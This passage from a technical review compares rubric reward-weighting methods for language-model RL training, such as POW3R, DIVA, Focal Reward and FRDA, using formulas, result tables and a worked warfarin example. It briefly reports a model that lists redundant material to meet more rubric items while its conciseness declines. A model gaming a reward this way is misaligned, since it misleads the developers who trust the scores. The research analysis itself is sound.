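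2. It divides $g_j$ by the average spread in the item's category, in which heavier items count for more. The result, $\rho_j$, is above 1 if the item varies more than its category does on average.
3. It blends this ratio with 1, giving $0.5 + 0.5\rho_j$, and clips the result to between 0.67 and 1.5.
4. It moves $\alpha_j$ one fifth of the way from its old value to the new one.

With $K$ categories in the rubric, the reward is

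$$R(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\sum_{j\in k} w_j\alpha_j\, v_j(y)}{\sum_{j\in k} w_j\alpha_j}.$$

Every category gets an equal share of the reward, regardless of its items' weights. If all the factors within each category are equal, they cancel, leaving the category-balanced reward that Tyagi and colleagues use for comparison.

The lower limit of 0.67 lets an item with constant verdicts keep much of its weight in case those verdicts start to vary. An item alone in its category is never reweighted, because its factor cancels out of the numerator and denominator. The image-and-text rubrics have a median of seven items and as many as six categories, which probably leaves POW3R only one or two items in many categories.

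### Scores after training with POW3R

Tyagi and colleagues trained three models on their image-and-text dataset and three on HealthBench. They used 16 answers per group and averaged three runs for each combination of model and reward. The scores below are percentages on 1,000 image-and-text test prompts and 500 difficult HealthBench prompts.

| Dataset and model | Untrained | Plain weighted sum | Category-balanced | POW3R |
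|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and text, Qwen3-VL-4B | 42.6 | 47.1 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| Image and text, Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.8 | 49.5 | 50.4 | 51.6 |
| Image and text, Gemma 3 4B | 34.1 | 35.8 | 36.7 | 37.8 |
| HealthBench, Qwen3-4B | 28.0 | 29.6 | 30.5 | 32.7 |
| HealthBench, Qwen3-8B | 27.8 | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.5 |
| HealthBench, Gemma 3 4B | 24.3 | 25.4 | 27.1 | 28.1 |

POW3R came first in all six settings. The image-and-text evaluation uses the plain weighted sum, and models trained with POW3R scored higher on it than models trained with that sum as their reward. The average gain over the plain sum was 2.2 points. Category balancing alone, which never adapts to the model, gained 1.0 points, so at most 1.2 points can come from the changing factors. The results don't include the variation between the three runs, but if POW3R and the category-balanced reward were equally good, POW3R would win in all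 six settings only about 1 time in 64.

POW3R also raised the share of image-and-text prompts on which the answer met every required item; for Qwen3-VL-4B, the share was 20.2%, compared with 17.9% with the plain sum. On HealthBench, it led on this measure for only one of the three models. On six outside benchmarks for models that read images, it had the best score in 14 of 18 comparisons, always by less than a point.

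An all-or-nothing reward, which gave a point only for meeting every required item, barely changed the models, with Qwen3-VL-4B going from 42.6 to 42.8. The untrained model met every required item on only 14.7% of the test prompts, so many training groups probably contained no successful response and produced no update.

### When the lead appears

Tyagi and colleagues report that POW3R reaches a given score in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps than the fixed-weight rewards. They checked Qwen3-VL-4B on separate validation prompts every 83 steps and recorded when it first passed each score:

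| Validation score | Plain weighted sum | Category-balanced | POW3R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | step 249 | step 166 | step 83 |
| 46 | step 249 | step 332 | step 83 |
| 47 | step 415 | step 415 | step 166 |
| 48 | step 581 | step 581 | step 166 |
| 50 | not reached | not reached | step 249 |

The published range comes from comparing POW3R with the slower of the two alternatives in each row. POW3R needed 2 to 3.5 times fewer steps than the faster alternative.

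The timing is hard to reconcile with the algorithm. A prompt's factors all equal 1 the first time the model trains on it, so POW3R's reward is then the same as the category-balanced reward. The two methods can diverge only once prompts start to repeat, which can happen before step 83 only if each step covers more than 96 of the 8,000 training prompts.

The paper doesn't state how many prompts a step covers, but its batch settings (one per GPU, eight GPUs and four accumulation steps) multiply to 32. If that means 32 prompts, the first epoch ends at step 250, just after POW3R passed its last threshold. If it means 32 answers, each step covers two prompts, and the run ends at step 664 without repeating any. Tyagi and colleagues report factors that differ from 1, so some prompts must have repeated, and the description of either the batches or the updates is probably incomplete. Still, the reweighting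 as described can't explain the lead at step 83, though chance differences between runs might.

### Testing the explanation on the warfarin rubric

Tyagi and colleagues attribute the gains to the wider spread of rewards that comes from moving weight to items whose scores vary, but GRPO divides by that spread. To show what remains after the division, the calculation below applies POW3R's published settings to stage one of the four-item warfarin example. The calculation is not from the paper.

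At stage one, all eight answers score the same on items A (emergency care) and B (the drug interaction). Two meet C (other medicines) and four meet D (headings). Suppose all four items are in one category and the factors have settled.

| Item | Weight | Factor before clipping | Factor | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 6.70 |
| B | 7 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 4.69 |
| C | 3 | 2.81 | 1.50 | 4.50 |
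| D | 1 | 3.17 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Total | 21 | | | 17.39 |

Item C's share of the reward rises from 14% to 26%, and D's from 5% to 9%. All the gaps between answers grow by 81%, as does the spread. But both varying items have hit the upper limit, so C is still worth exactly three times as much as D, and the standardized advantages don't change, ranging from +1.98 for the best answer to −0.90 for the worst. This is likely to happen whenever constant items hold more than about half of a category's weight and the varying items have similar spreads.

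The result changes if D, as a style item, has its own category. These are the shares of the variance:

| Reward | C (other medicines) | D (headings) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted sum | 87% | 13% |
| Category-balanced | 2% | 98% |
| POW3R | 6% | 94% |

Category balancing gives item D half of the reward, although D is worth only one of the rubric's 21 points. Item C shares the other half with two constant items and gets 7.5% of the total. POW3R takes some weight from those constant items and raises C to 14%, which partly reverses the dilution from category balancing. Headings still have far more influence under POW3R than under the plain sum.

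POW3R can also change the balance between varying items within a category if their factors stay below the upper limit. In a category with only two items of equal weight, one met by 8 of 16 answers and the other by 15, the factors settle at 1.17 and 0.83, so the evenly split item counts for 42% more. Under standardization, then, POW3R can affect training only by changing the weight ratios among varying items, within or between categories.

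The actual reweighting was milder than in the example. One update can move a factor only to between 0.93 and 1.10. Over the whole run on Qwen3-VL-4B, the factors' standard deviation within a category averaged between 0.06 and 0.09, similar to the 0.08 that a single update would give if it sent half the items to each extreme. It is somewhat surprising that such small adjustments would add about a point to the score.

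### DIVA: weighting by variance alone

Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Work*, use a method called DIVA (DIscriminative VAriance weighting), which bases an item's weight on how well it distinguishes the answers in the current group. For yes/no verdicts, the reward is

$$R(y) = \frac{\sum_j (V_j + \varepsilon)\, v_j(y)}{\sum_j (V_j + \varepsilon)}, \qquad V_j = \bar v_j(1-\bar v_j),$$

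as given by Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. The formula contains no points from the rubric's author.

DIVA counts an item's variation more than once because it weights each item by $V_j$, the variance of its verdicts within the group. An item uncorrelated with the others then contributes to the variance of the reward in proportion to $V_j^3$. In a group of eight, an item that splits the answers evenly contributes 12 times as much as an item with one dissenting verdict, compared with 2.3 times as much under equal weights.

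At stage one of the warfarin example, using headings becomes worth more than asking about other medicines, because four answers use headings and only two ask. Item D's share of the variance rises from 13% under the plain sum to 70%.

Cook and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and report an 11.8% improvement in win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a judge compares answers to general instructions. Their approach outperformed both existing checklist methods and reward models that give one overall score. The approach also includes writing a checklist for each prompt, so the 11.8% doesn't measure the effect of the weighting alone.

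### Focal Reward: weighting by room for improvement

*Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) raises the weight of items on which the model's better answers still score poorly. These items may need more work than evenly split ones. The name refers to focal loss, which gives more weight to neglected classes when training a classifier.

The judge compares the answers in pairs and scores each one from 0 to 10 on every rubric item. The training program adds up the weighted scores, and the answer with the higher total wins the pair. The winner gets +2 for a clear win or +1 for a narrow one, and the loser gets −2 or −1. An answer's reward is the sum of these results over its comparisons with the rest of the group.

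Focal Reward calculates these rewards twice. The first calculation uses the original weights $w_j$ and gives each answer a reward $R_i$. The method then estimates how far the group has mastered each item,

$$P_j = \frac{1}{10}\sum_i r_i\, \bar s_{ij}, \qquad r_i = \frac{e^{R_i/10}}{\sum_k e^{R_k/10}},$$

where $\bar s_{ij}$ is answer $i$'s average score on item $j$. The factor $r_i$ makes answers that won more comparisons count for more. The second calculation multiplies each weight by

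$$(1 - P_j + \varepsilon)^2,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant, and rescales the weights to their original total. An item with an average score of 5 out of 10 keeps about a quarter of its weight before rescaling, and an item with an average of 9 keeps about 1%.

An item that every answer fails completely gets the largest multiplier, but the extra weight still can't separate the answers. With uncorrelated yes/no items, an ordinary weighted sum, and all answers counted equally, an item's weighted spread would be largest when one answer in six meets it. Under POW3R and DIVA, the spread is largest when half the answers meet it.

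Huang and colleagues trained three models with groups of eight answers, using GSPO, a method similar to GRPO that applies clipping to whole answers instead of single tokens. They trained with each reward twice, once starting from equal weights and once from weights predicted by GPT-4o. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks, including HealthBench and AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Model | Fixed, equal | Fixed, GPT-4o | Focal, from equal | Focal, from GPT-4o |
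|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43.49 | 43.25 | 45.68 | 45.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.01 | 58.64 | 60.02 | 59.96 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 65.47 | 66.36 | 67.91 | 68.86 |

The better Focal Reward version beat the best fixed-weight baseline by 2.19, 1.38 and 2.50 points. The gains were similar between runs with the same starting weights, ranging from 1.32 to 2.50 points. The benchmarks are separate from the training rubrics, so the gains don't merely reflect higher training reward.

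The hardest items improved most. On items where Qwen2.5-7B averaged below 5 out of 10 before training, fixed weights raised the average from 3.24 to 5.24, and Focal Reward raised it to 5.71. Scores on easy items were almost identical under the two methods (9.51 and 9.50). Answers were also about 20% shorter with Focal Reward than with fixed weights.

Two further runs, on the same model and four general benchmarks, each removed part of the method. The full method averaged 48.62, and fixed equal weights averaged 46.15. Keeping the first set of recalculated weights throughout training gave 46.04, so a one-time correction had no benefit. Counting all answers equally when estimating $P_j$, instead of focusing on the better ones, gave 46.70. Losing most of the gain this way is surprising, because the weights would still have favoured difficult items. Either the focus on better answers matters a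 great deal, or part of the difference comes from variation between runs.

The pairwise scoring makes it hard to apply these results to an ordinary rubric reward. Once one answer clearly beats another, widening the margin doesn't change the reward, so weights matter only when they change which answer wins or whether the win is clear. A plain weighted sum has no such limit, and reweighting could have a larger or smaller effect there.

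### Rubric Response Theory: estimating quality from the verdicts

Yazdani and colleagues, at the University of British Columbia and Microsoft, replace the weighted sum with a statistical model from educational testing. Their Rubric Response Theory treats a rubric like an exam and each answer like a student of unknown ability. Every item has a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, which measures how sharply the item separates good answers from poor ones. An answer of quality $z$ meets the item with probability

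$$\Phi\bigl(a_j(z - b_j)\bigr),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Before seeing any verdicts, the method assumes that quality follows a normal distribution with mean zero. The reward is the most probable value of $z$, given all the verdicts on the answer. A small neural network predicts difficulty and discrimination from the text of the prompt and the item, and training updates the network as new verdicts come in.

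This model gives more weight to unlikely verdicts. If an item has a 10% chance of being met, meeting it provides nine times as much evidence as failing it, and the ratio reverses at 90%. Two answers with the same number of points can therefore get different rewards, which reduces ties.

Constant items don't cancel exactly either, because the reward isn't a sum of separate contributions. When every answer meets an item, all the estimates rise, but by different amounts. Yazdani and colleagues point out that constant items can therefore influence the advantages. Standardization removes this influence in any group with only two different rewards, because the advantages then depend only on how many answers get each reward.

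The experiments trained Qwen3.5-4B on four datasets, with groups of eight answers and GPT-5.5 as the judge. They also tested POW3R and DIVA, which makes this a rare direct comparison of the methods. Scores are the average percentage of available points.

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 70.0 |
| Plain weighted sum | 73.8 |
| DIVA | 73.1 |
| POW3R | 74.7 |
| Rubric Response Theory, difficulty from pass rates | 73.8–73.9 |
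| Rubric Response Theory, network not updated | 75.2 |
| Rubric Response Theory, network updated | 75.5 |

The full method gained 1.7 points over the plain sum on both this measure and the unweighted share of items met, and it produced shorter answers. Setting difficulty from pass rates and treating all items as equally discriminating gave no gain, so the statistical model alone doesn't explain the improvement. The predictions from the text seem to matter more.

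Pass rates estimated from eight answers are noisy. Among items that 10–90% of answers met in a larger sample, 26–32% were met by most answers in one group of eight but missed by most in a separate group of eight. DIVA depends on the same kind of estimate, which may be one reason it scored below the plain sum.

Each condition had only one training run, so the confidence intervals cover differences between prompts but not between runs. In tests with two other models, the share of items met was 0.2 points lower with the method than with the plain sum for Qwen3.5-2B, and 0.1 points higher for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The 1.7-point gain may be specific to one model or partly due to chance.

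The comparison with POW3R also has a timing problem. Three of the datasets have 5,000 training prompts, and each step uses 32, so the first epoch lasts 156 steps. For the plain sum and Rubric Response Theory, Yazdani and colleagues selected checkpoints from step 150 or earlier on those datasets. If they also selected POW3R checkpoints that early, its factors were still 1 on three of the four datasets. Its 0.9-point gain would then come mostly from category balancing or chance, and would be little evidence of whether adaptive weights help.

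A separate test added errors to the judge's verdicts on 30% of the items. On medical prompts with an error level of 0.10, the similarity to advantages from error-free verdicts with equal weights was 66.6% for the plain sum, 64.1% for POW3R and 60.4% for DIVA. Errors make a constant item appear to vary, and POW3R and DIVA respond by giving it more weight. A version of Rubric Response Theory fitted separately to each rubric reached 72.1%, because it can assign a low discrimination to an item whose verdicts don't fit those of the other items.

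### What happens to the author's priorities

None of the four methods changes the advantages at stage two of the warfarin example. Only the headings vary at that stage, and standardization cancels an item's weight when no other item varies.

Stage three is more informative. In it, answer 1 uses headings but omits the emergency advice. The advantages below are also calculated from the published formulas, not reported in the papers. The calculations assume that POW3R's factors settled during stage two. For Focal Reward, they assume yes/no verdicts, equal credit for every win and a negligible $\varepsilon$. For Rubric Response Theory, they use the version based on pass rates.

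| Reward | Answer 1, headings only | Three answers with both | Four with emergency advice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted sum | −2.62 | +0.56 | +0.24 |
| POW3R, one category | −2.49 | +0.77 | +0.04 |
| POW3R, headings in their own category | +0.13 | +1.21 | −0.94 |
| Rubric Response Theory | −0.84 | +1.29 | −0.76 |
| Focal Reward | +0.24 | +1.20 | −0.96 |
| DIVA | +0.25 | +1.19 | −0.96 |

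Within one category, POW3R preserves the rubric author's ranking fairly well. Its limits allow the ratio between two weights to change by a factor of at most 2.24, so emergency care can fall from 10 times the weight of headings to about 4.5 times. The penalty for omitting emergency care hardly changes. Giving headings their own category does much more harm, because category balancing then makes them worth twice as much as emergency care. Answer 1 then gets a positive advantage, and the four answers that urge emergency care without headings get negative ones.

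DIVA and Focal Reward produce the same reversal for different reasons. DIVA does not use the points and gives headings more weight because the answers split evenly on them. Focal Reward starts from the points but shrinks the weight of emergency care almost to zero because nearly all the answers already meet that item. Focal Reward's actual judge gives scores from 0 to 10, which might soften the effect, but its formula has no lower limit comparable to POW3R's 0.67. A developer who wants to protect a nearly saturated safety item would need to add such a limit.

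Rubric Response Theory treats the two items almost equally here, much as equal weights would. The full version could penalize the omission more if its network predicted that the emergency item was easy and highly discriminating, but the author's 10 points would still play no part in the reward.

Reversals like these may be uncommon. Yazdani and colleagues found that, without added errors, the advantages from the author's points were 95–98% similar to those from equal weights on the three datasets with unequal points. The similarity was 95–97% for POW3R and 94–96% for DIVA. In most groups, the choice of weights changes the advantages only modestly, though the average similarity can be high even if the order of the answers reverses in a few groups.

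Huang and colleagues provide some evidence on whether importance weights help training. When the weights stayed fixed, using GPT-4o's weights instead of equal weights changed the average score by −0.24, +0.63 and +0.89 points. When Focal Reward adjusted the weights, the differences were −0.43, −0.06 and +0.95. These differences are smaller than most of the gains from reweighting. They also fit with the earlier finding by Gunjal and colleagues that removing importance labels did not reduce the HealthBench score. A language model assigned the importance in both studies, so weights from physicians or other experts might make more difference.

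## Training experiments that standardize items separately before adding them

POW3R, DIVA and Focal Reward change an item's weight but keep the order of GRPO's arithmetic, which adds up the items and then standardizes the total. Other researchers have reversed the order. For each prompt, their training programs do the following:

1. Centre each item's verdicts within the group and divide them by that item's own spread.
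2. Multiply the results by the item's weight.
3. Add up the items for each answer.
4. Rescale the sums so that the advantages have a convenient size.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, NVIDIA, January 2026) is the best-known version of this method. It applied the method to two or three rewards, such as correctness and length, that are the same for every prompt. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, October 2026) adapted it to groups of rubric items, and *V-Rubrics* applies it to single items. Most of the other tests also used rewards that don't vary by prompt, so they provide only limited evidence about rubrics.

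### What the reversed order does to the weights

Write $s_j = \sqrt{\bar v_j(1-\bar v_j)}$ for the spread of item $j$'s verdicts. After step 3, answer $i$ has the sum

$$H_i = \sum_j w_j\,\frac{v_{ij}-\bar v_j}{s_j} = \sum_j \frac{w_j}{s_j}\,(v_{ij}-\bar v_j).$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary centred reward in which $w_j/s_j$ has replaced $w_j$. Separate standardization is therefore another way of changing the weights, and it changes them in the opposite direction to DIVA. This is the factor each method applies in a group of eight, relative to an item on which the group splits evenly:

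| Answers that meet the item | Separate standardization | DIVA |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 or 5 | 1.03 | 0.94 |
| 2 or 6 | 1.15 | 0.75 |
| 1 or 7 | 1.51 | 0.44 |

DIVA treats an even split between passes and fails as a sign that an item is useful, while separate standardization removes the split's effect. If the items are uncorrelated, each varying item's share of the variance of the weighted sum is proportional to $w_j^2$, whatever its pass rate.

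For yes/no items, the correction is small, because two varying items in a group of eight can't differ in spread by more than that factor of 1.51. At stage one of the warfarin example, C (other medicines, 3 points) and D (headings, 1 point) have 87% and 13% of the variance under the plain sum. Separate standardization with the same weights makes it 90% and 10%. With equal weights, it's 50% and 50%. The advantages are:

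| Answers | Plain weighted sum | Separate, weights kept | Separate, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: other medicines and headings | +1.98 | +1.96 | +1.93 |
| 2: other medicines only | +1.26 | +1.33 | +0.52 |
| 3, 4, 5: headings only | −0.18 | −0.23 | +0.30 |
| 6, 7, 8: neither | −0.90 | −0.86 | −1.12 |

Standardizing the items before adding them barely changes the advantages here, but dropping the weights changes them a lot and gives positive advantages to answers that only use headings. Some of the methods below make both changes at once, so it matters which one produced their results.

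Separate standardization corrects more when items have graded scores than when they have yes/no scores. In the earlier example, a 9-point item on which half the answers scored 0.7 and half scored 0.8 had less influence than an evenly split 1-point yes/no item. Standardizing the items separately restores the nine-to-one ratio between their weights. But it would do the same if the scores were 0.70 and 0.71, and a gap that small may be only noise from the judge.

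A constant item still contributes nothing, because its centred verdicts are all zero before the division. *V-Rubrics* notes this about its own formula. At stage two of the warfarin example, only the headings vary, so they still determine the whole update, but its size depends on step 4. Xia and colleagues rescale within the group, which gives ±1, as GRPO does. Liu and colleagues rescale over the whole batch, so the weight still affects the update's size, as it did with the batch-wide divisor described earlier. The formula in *V-Rubrics* has no final rescaling, so the headings would produce only ±0.048, matching their 1/21 share of the rubric's points. When the weights are kept, the choice of final divisor therefore affects stage two more than the order of the first three steps does.

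### The cost of a lone dissenter

If seven of eight answers meet an item, the one that doesn't gets −2.65 on that item before weighting, and the others get +0.38. Ordinary standardization produces the same −2.65 only if nothing else in the rubric varies. Separate standardization always produces it, then adds the scores from the other items. The failing answer's score on the item becomes more negative as the group grows, reaching −3.87 if one answer in 16 fails and −7.94 if one in 64 does.

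This can be what a rubric author wants. At stage three of the warfarin example, answer 1 uses headings but omits the emergency advice. Separate standardization with the original weights gives it −2.63, almost the same as the plain sum. Equal weights give it −1.48, still a clear penalty, while DIVA and Focal Reward gave it a positive advantage. The four answers that urge emergency care without headings do worse under equal weights, getting −0.56.

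The same arithmetic is harmful when the nearly saturated item is trivial. Suppose four of the eight answers name the drug interaction, and one of those four is the only answer in the group without headings. With equal weights, that answer gets an advantage of −1.48, while the four that miss the interaction get −0.56, so training discourages a medically correct answer most strongly. With the original weights of 7 for the interaction and 1 for headings, the same answer gets a positive advantage.

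Judge errors are a related danger. If the judge wrongly fails one response on an item that every other response passes, the error is indistinguishable from a real lone failure. In a group of sixteen, separate standardization gives such an error about twice the effect, per point of weight, of a correct verdict on an evenly split item.

Standardizing items before adding them can also create differences between answers with equal totals. Suppose each of four answers meets exactly one of three 1-point items, and two of the answers meet the same one. All four earn 1 point, so GRPO gives them all zero advantage. With separate standardization, the two answers that share an item get −0.15 each, and the other two get +0.15 because they met rarer items. Dividing by the group's spread at the end turns these into full-sized advantages of −1 and +1. The model then learns to prefer answers that meet rarer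 items, a preference the rubric's author never expressed.

### GDPO and the tool-calling runs

Liu and colleagues motivate GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) with a group of two answers and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, GRPO gives the answers −1 and +1. If the totals are 0 and 2, it gives them −1 and +1 again. They argue that the second group should produce a stronger signal, since the better answer satisfied both requirements instead of one. GDPO gives ±1 in the first case and ±2 in the second, before its batch-wide rescaling. (They print 0.71 and 1.41 because they use the sample standard deviation.)

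GRPO loses the size of the gap here. Centring the rewards without dividing by the standard deviation would keep it too, giving advantages of ±0.5 and ±1. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, but they count how many distinct sets of advantages each method can produce in larger groups, and GDPO produces by far the most. More distinctions may not be better, though. One of their examples is also wrong. In it, three answers tie because the first two meet one requirement and the third meets the other. They state that GDPO gives these answers nonzero advantages, but at equal weights the two standardized rewards are exact opposites and cancel, so every advantage is zero.

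The experiments are more persuasive than the counting. In the main one, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct learned to call software tools from 4,000 examples, with four answers per prompt. A format reward of 0 or 1 checked the structure of the output, and a correctness reward from −3 to 3 compared the tool calls with the right ones. The scores are averages over five runs on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use:

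| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the divisor | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

With a three-billion-parameter model, GDPO's lead over GRPO shrank to 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 points in format.

The 0% average means that all five runs without the divisor failed to learn the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to instability. Removing the divisor doesn't change the balance between the two rewards within a group, so that can't be the cause, but it does change the balance between groups, which may be. If a group ties on correctness and splits evenly on format, its advantages without the divisor are ±0.5. If it ties on format and splits evenly between the best and worst correctness scores, they are ±3. GRPO gives ±1 in both cases, so relative to correctness, it weights format six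 times as heavily as the version without the divisor.

This complicates the earlier case for dropping the divisor. The small reward gaps in Tang and colleagues' route planner reflected only minor matters such as comfort, but the small gap in the tool-calling runs reflected something the model also had to learn. Dropping the divisor preserves the points the rubric's author assigned, so the model may not learn a requirement that was given too few.

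Liu and colleagues also trained three models on competition mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying under 4,000 tokens. GDPO beat GRPO by 2.3 to 6.3 points on AIME, a hard US competition. But all three models were less accurate on AIME after GDPO than before any training, though the smallest lost only 0.4 points. Both methods greatly reduced the share of overlong answers, from 91.5% to 6.5% with GDPO on the smallest model, and some of that reduction lowered accuracy.

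### When an easy reward wins regardless of its weight

In the mathematics runs, the length reward was much easier to earn than the correctness reward. With equal weights, the smallest model reached an almost full length score within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. This led Liu and colleagues to test different weights by training DeepSeek-R1-7B with the correctness weight fixed at 1 and the length weight set to 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25.

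Lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 had almost no effect. On AIME, the share of overlong answers changed by at most 0.4 points under GRPO and 1.3 points under GDPO, and it did not always increase. The share rose clearly only when the weight was lowered to 0.25.

Dividing each reward by its own spread may partly explain why GDPO was insensitive to the length weight. As overlong answers become rare, the spread shrinks and the effective weight $w_j/s_j$ grows. In a group of 16 with one overlong answer, a length weight of 0.5 gives an effective weight of 2.07 (0.5/0.242), slightly more than the 2 (1/0.5) that a weight of 1 gives when half the group is overlong. But GRPO was just as insensitive, so this can't be the whole explanation. A model can learn to write less far more easily than it can learn to solve harder problems. In the gradient of the expected reward, the weight multiplies $\nabla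 p_j$, which is presumably large for the length reward. Halving the weight slows learning without changing where the model ends up, unless the correctness reward opposes shorter answers strongly enough.

The remedy that Liu and colleagues tested was to pay the length reward only if the answer was also correct. These are the AIME results:

| Training of DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | Over 4,000 tokens |
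|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length paid only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length paid only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

GDPO with the conditional reward was the only version that beat the untrained model on AIME. The condition was less reliable with GRPO, which lost about a point on three of the other four mathematics benchmarks and stayed level on the fourth. The weights also began to work as intended, since lowering the weight of the conditional reward from 1 to 0.25 steadily raised the share of overlong answers under both methods.

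A rubric could make one item's points depend on another item in the same way, but the choice of condition matters. At stage two of the warfarin example, every answer urges emergency care, so awarding heading points only to answers that do so would change nothing. No answer names the drug interaction, so if heading points required that instead, all eight answers would tie and the headings would not dominate the update. The model would learn nothing from the group, which may be preferable to learning to format. This condition withholds only the heading points, whereas the gates described earlier set the whole reward to zero.

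### Conciseness falls while the rubric score rises

Xia and colleagues begin with a problem they observed while training Qwen3-4B on chat rubrics. The total rubric score kept rising, but the model's win rate rose and then fell on Arena-Hard v2.0, where a judge compares answers to difficult user requests.

To find the problem, they had GPT-5.4 sort the rubric items into five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, reasoning helpfulness, communication style and safety. The score for communication style stagnated while the total rose. They then removed from each dimension's score the part that the preceding dimensions could predict, and the remainder for communication style fell clearly. In the answers behind the decline, the model listed irrelevant or redundant material to meet more items. They also picked out the items that ask for conciseness, and the score on those fell steadily.

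Negative covariance between items could explain this. If longer answers meet more content items but fail the conciseness item, training can work against conciseness, just as listing anatomical factors outweighed brevity in the nursemaid's elbow example. In the chat rubrics, the dimensions that rose held much more of the weight than those that stagnated or fell, so the same thing could happen on many prompts.

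Their remedy, Fair-Race Dimension Aggregation (FRDA), calculates a weighted score for each rubric dimension, usually two to five per prompt. It standardizes each dimension's score within the group, averages the results with equal weights, and standardizes the average. Item weights still matter within a dimension, but a dimension's influence no longer depends on how many items it has or how many points they carry. In the nursemaid's elbow example, the list and the brevity item would cancel exactly if they belonged to different dimensions, and training would no longer discourage brevity.

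Standardizing by dimension also prevents the dilution that constant items caused in the category-balanced reward. If headings had their own category at stage one of the warfarin example, FRDA would give them 50% of the variance instead of 98%. That is much better but still high, because the rubric's author assigned headings only a quarter of the points that vary.

Xia and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 600 steps in each of three domains, with 6,400 prompts per domain and groups of eight. Since the problem appears late in training, they averaged the scores from steps 400 to 600:

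| Benchmark | Untrained | Plain weighted sum | FRDA | Gain over plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2.0 (chat) | 61.75 | 67.41 | 72.46 | +5.05 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 60.65 | 79.56 | 83.16 | +3.60 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 36.36 | 40.71 | 49.70 | +8.99 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 34.59 | 53.76 | 55.68 | +1.92 |

FRDA also beat Rubric Dropout, Yang and colleagues' method of ignoring random items, on the chat and science benchmarks, and roughly matched it on HealthBench. The largest gain, 9 points on GPQA Diamond, amounts to only about 18 of the benchmark's 198 questions, and Xia and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs. Still, all four differences favor FRDA. The gain was smallest in medicine, where the rubrics spread their weight most evenly across dimensions, as one would expect if imbalance between dimensions is the problem.

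FRDA's total rubric score stayed close to the plain sum's at nearly every step, so slower training doesn't explain its advantage. The two models earned about the same number of points, but in different ways. At the five late checkpoints, FRDA's answers on Arena-Hard were 12–30% shorter than the plain sum's. Between steps 400 and 600, however, average length still rose by 37% with FRDA, compared with 38% with the plain sum, so FRDA seems to have reduced the problem without stopping it.

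### Separating the new order from the new weights

FRDA standardizes each dimension separately and replaces the dimensions' original weights with equal ones. Xia and colleagues tested equal weights without the separate standardization by averaging the dimensions' raw scores. On Arena-Hard, this did 2.65 points worse than the plain sum in late training. They explain that it replaced one imbalance with another, because dimensions with widely varying scores dominated the average.

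That average is essentially the category-balanced reward, which beat the plain sum by an average of one point in the experiments by Tyagi and colleagues. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the categories, rubrics and benchmarks all differ. Tyagi and colleagues measured success with rubrics, whereas Arena-Hard compares whole answers and can penalize padding. Neither result is enough to conclude that equal weights help or hurt in general.

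FRDA's results show that the two changes work well together. But because no run combined separate standardization with the original weights, it is unclear whether a developer could keep the rubric author's priorities between dimensions and still get the benefit.

*V-Rubrics* comes closer to that test. It standardizes every item separately and keeps the weights, as shares of the rubric's total. In its experiments on a model that reads images, this method averaged 68.04 across four general and academic measures, compared with 67.74 for adding up the rubric first and standardizing the total. But it also gives credit only to the part of the answer up to the sentence that supports the verdict, so the 0.30-point difference reflects two changes, and it is small even for the two combined. One would expect a small difference with yes/no items, since standardizing before adding did little on its own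 to change the warfarin advantages.

Another comparison by Xia and colleagues found no benefit from standardizing before adding. They combined the rubric score with a score from a reward model trained on people's preferences between whole answers. Adding the two scores directly gave 78.12 on Arena-Hard in late training, and treating the preference score as one more dimension in FRDA gave 78.13. The preference score alone gave 77.08, so the rubric added only about one point either way. Removing the part of the preference score that the rubric dimensions could already predict raised the result to 79.58. Separate standardization equalizes spreads but leaves correlations in place, so a quality that two rewards both measure is still counted twice.

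### Rewards with very different spreads

The largest effects come from fixed rewards whose spreads differ greatly. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics without correct answers to check against. One reward was based on how many of the seven sampled answers agreed on the final result, plus a small bonus for format. The other measured the model's confidence in each word it wrote. In one comparison, they changed only whether they standardized the rewards before or after adding them. On GSM8K, the version that standardized them first peaked at 73.0% and scored 67.2% at step 280. The version that added them first peaked at 69.4% and fell to 46.5%.

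To see which reward was driving the update, they also split the training loss into one part per reward and calculated how strongly each part pushed on the probabilities of the words in the answers. They didn't carry the calculation through to the model's parameters, so it took little enough compute to run at every step. When they added the rewards before standardizing, the confidence reward pushed 10 to 20 times as hard as the agreement reward throughout training. When they standardized the rewards separately, the two pushed about equally hard.

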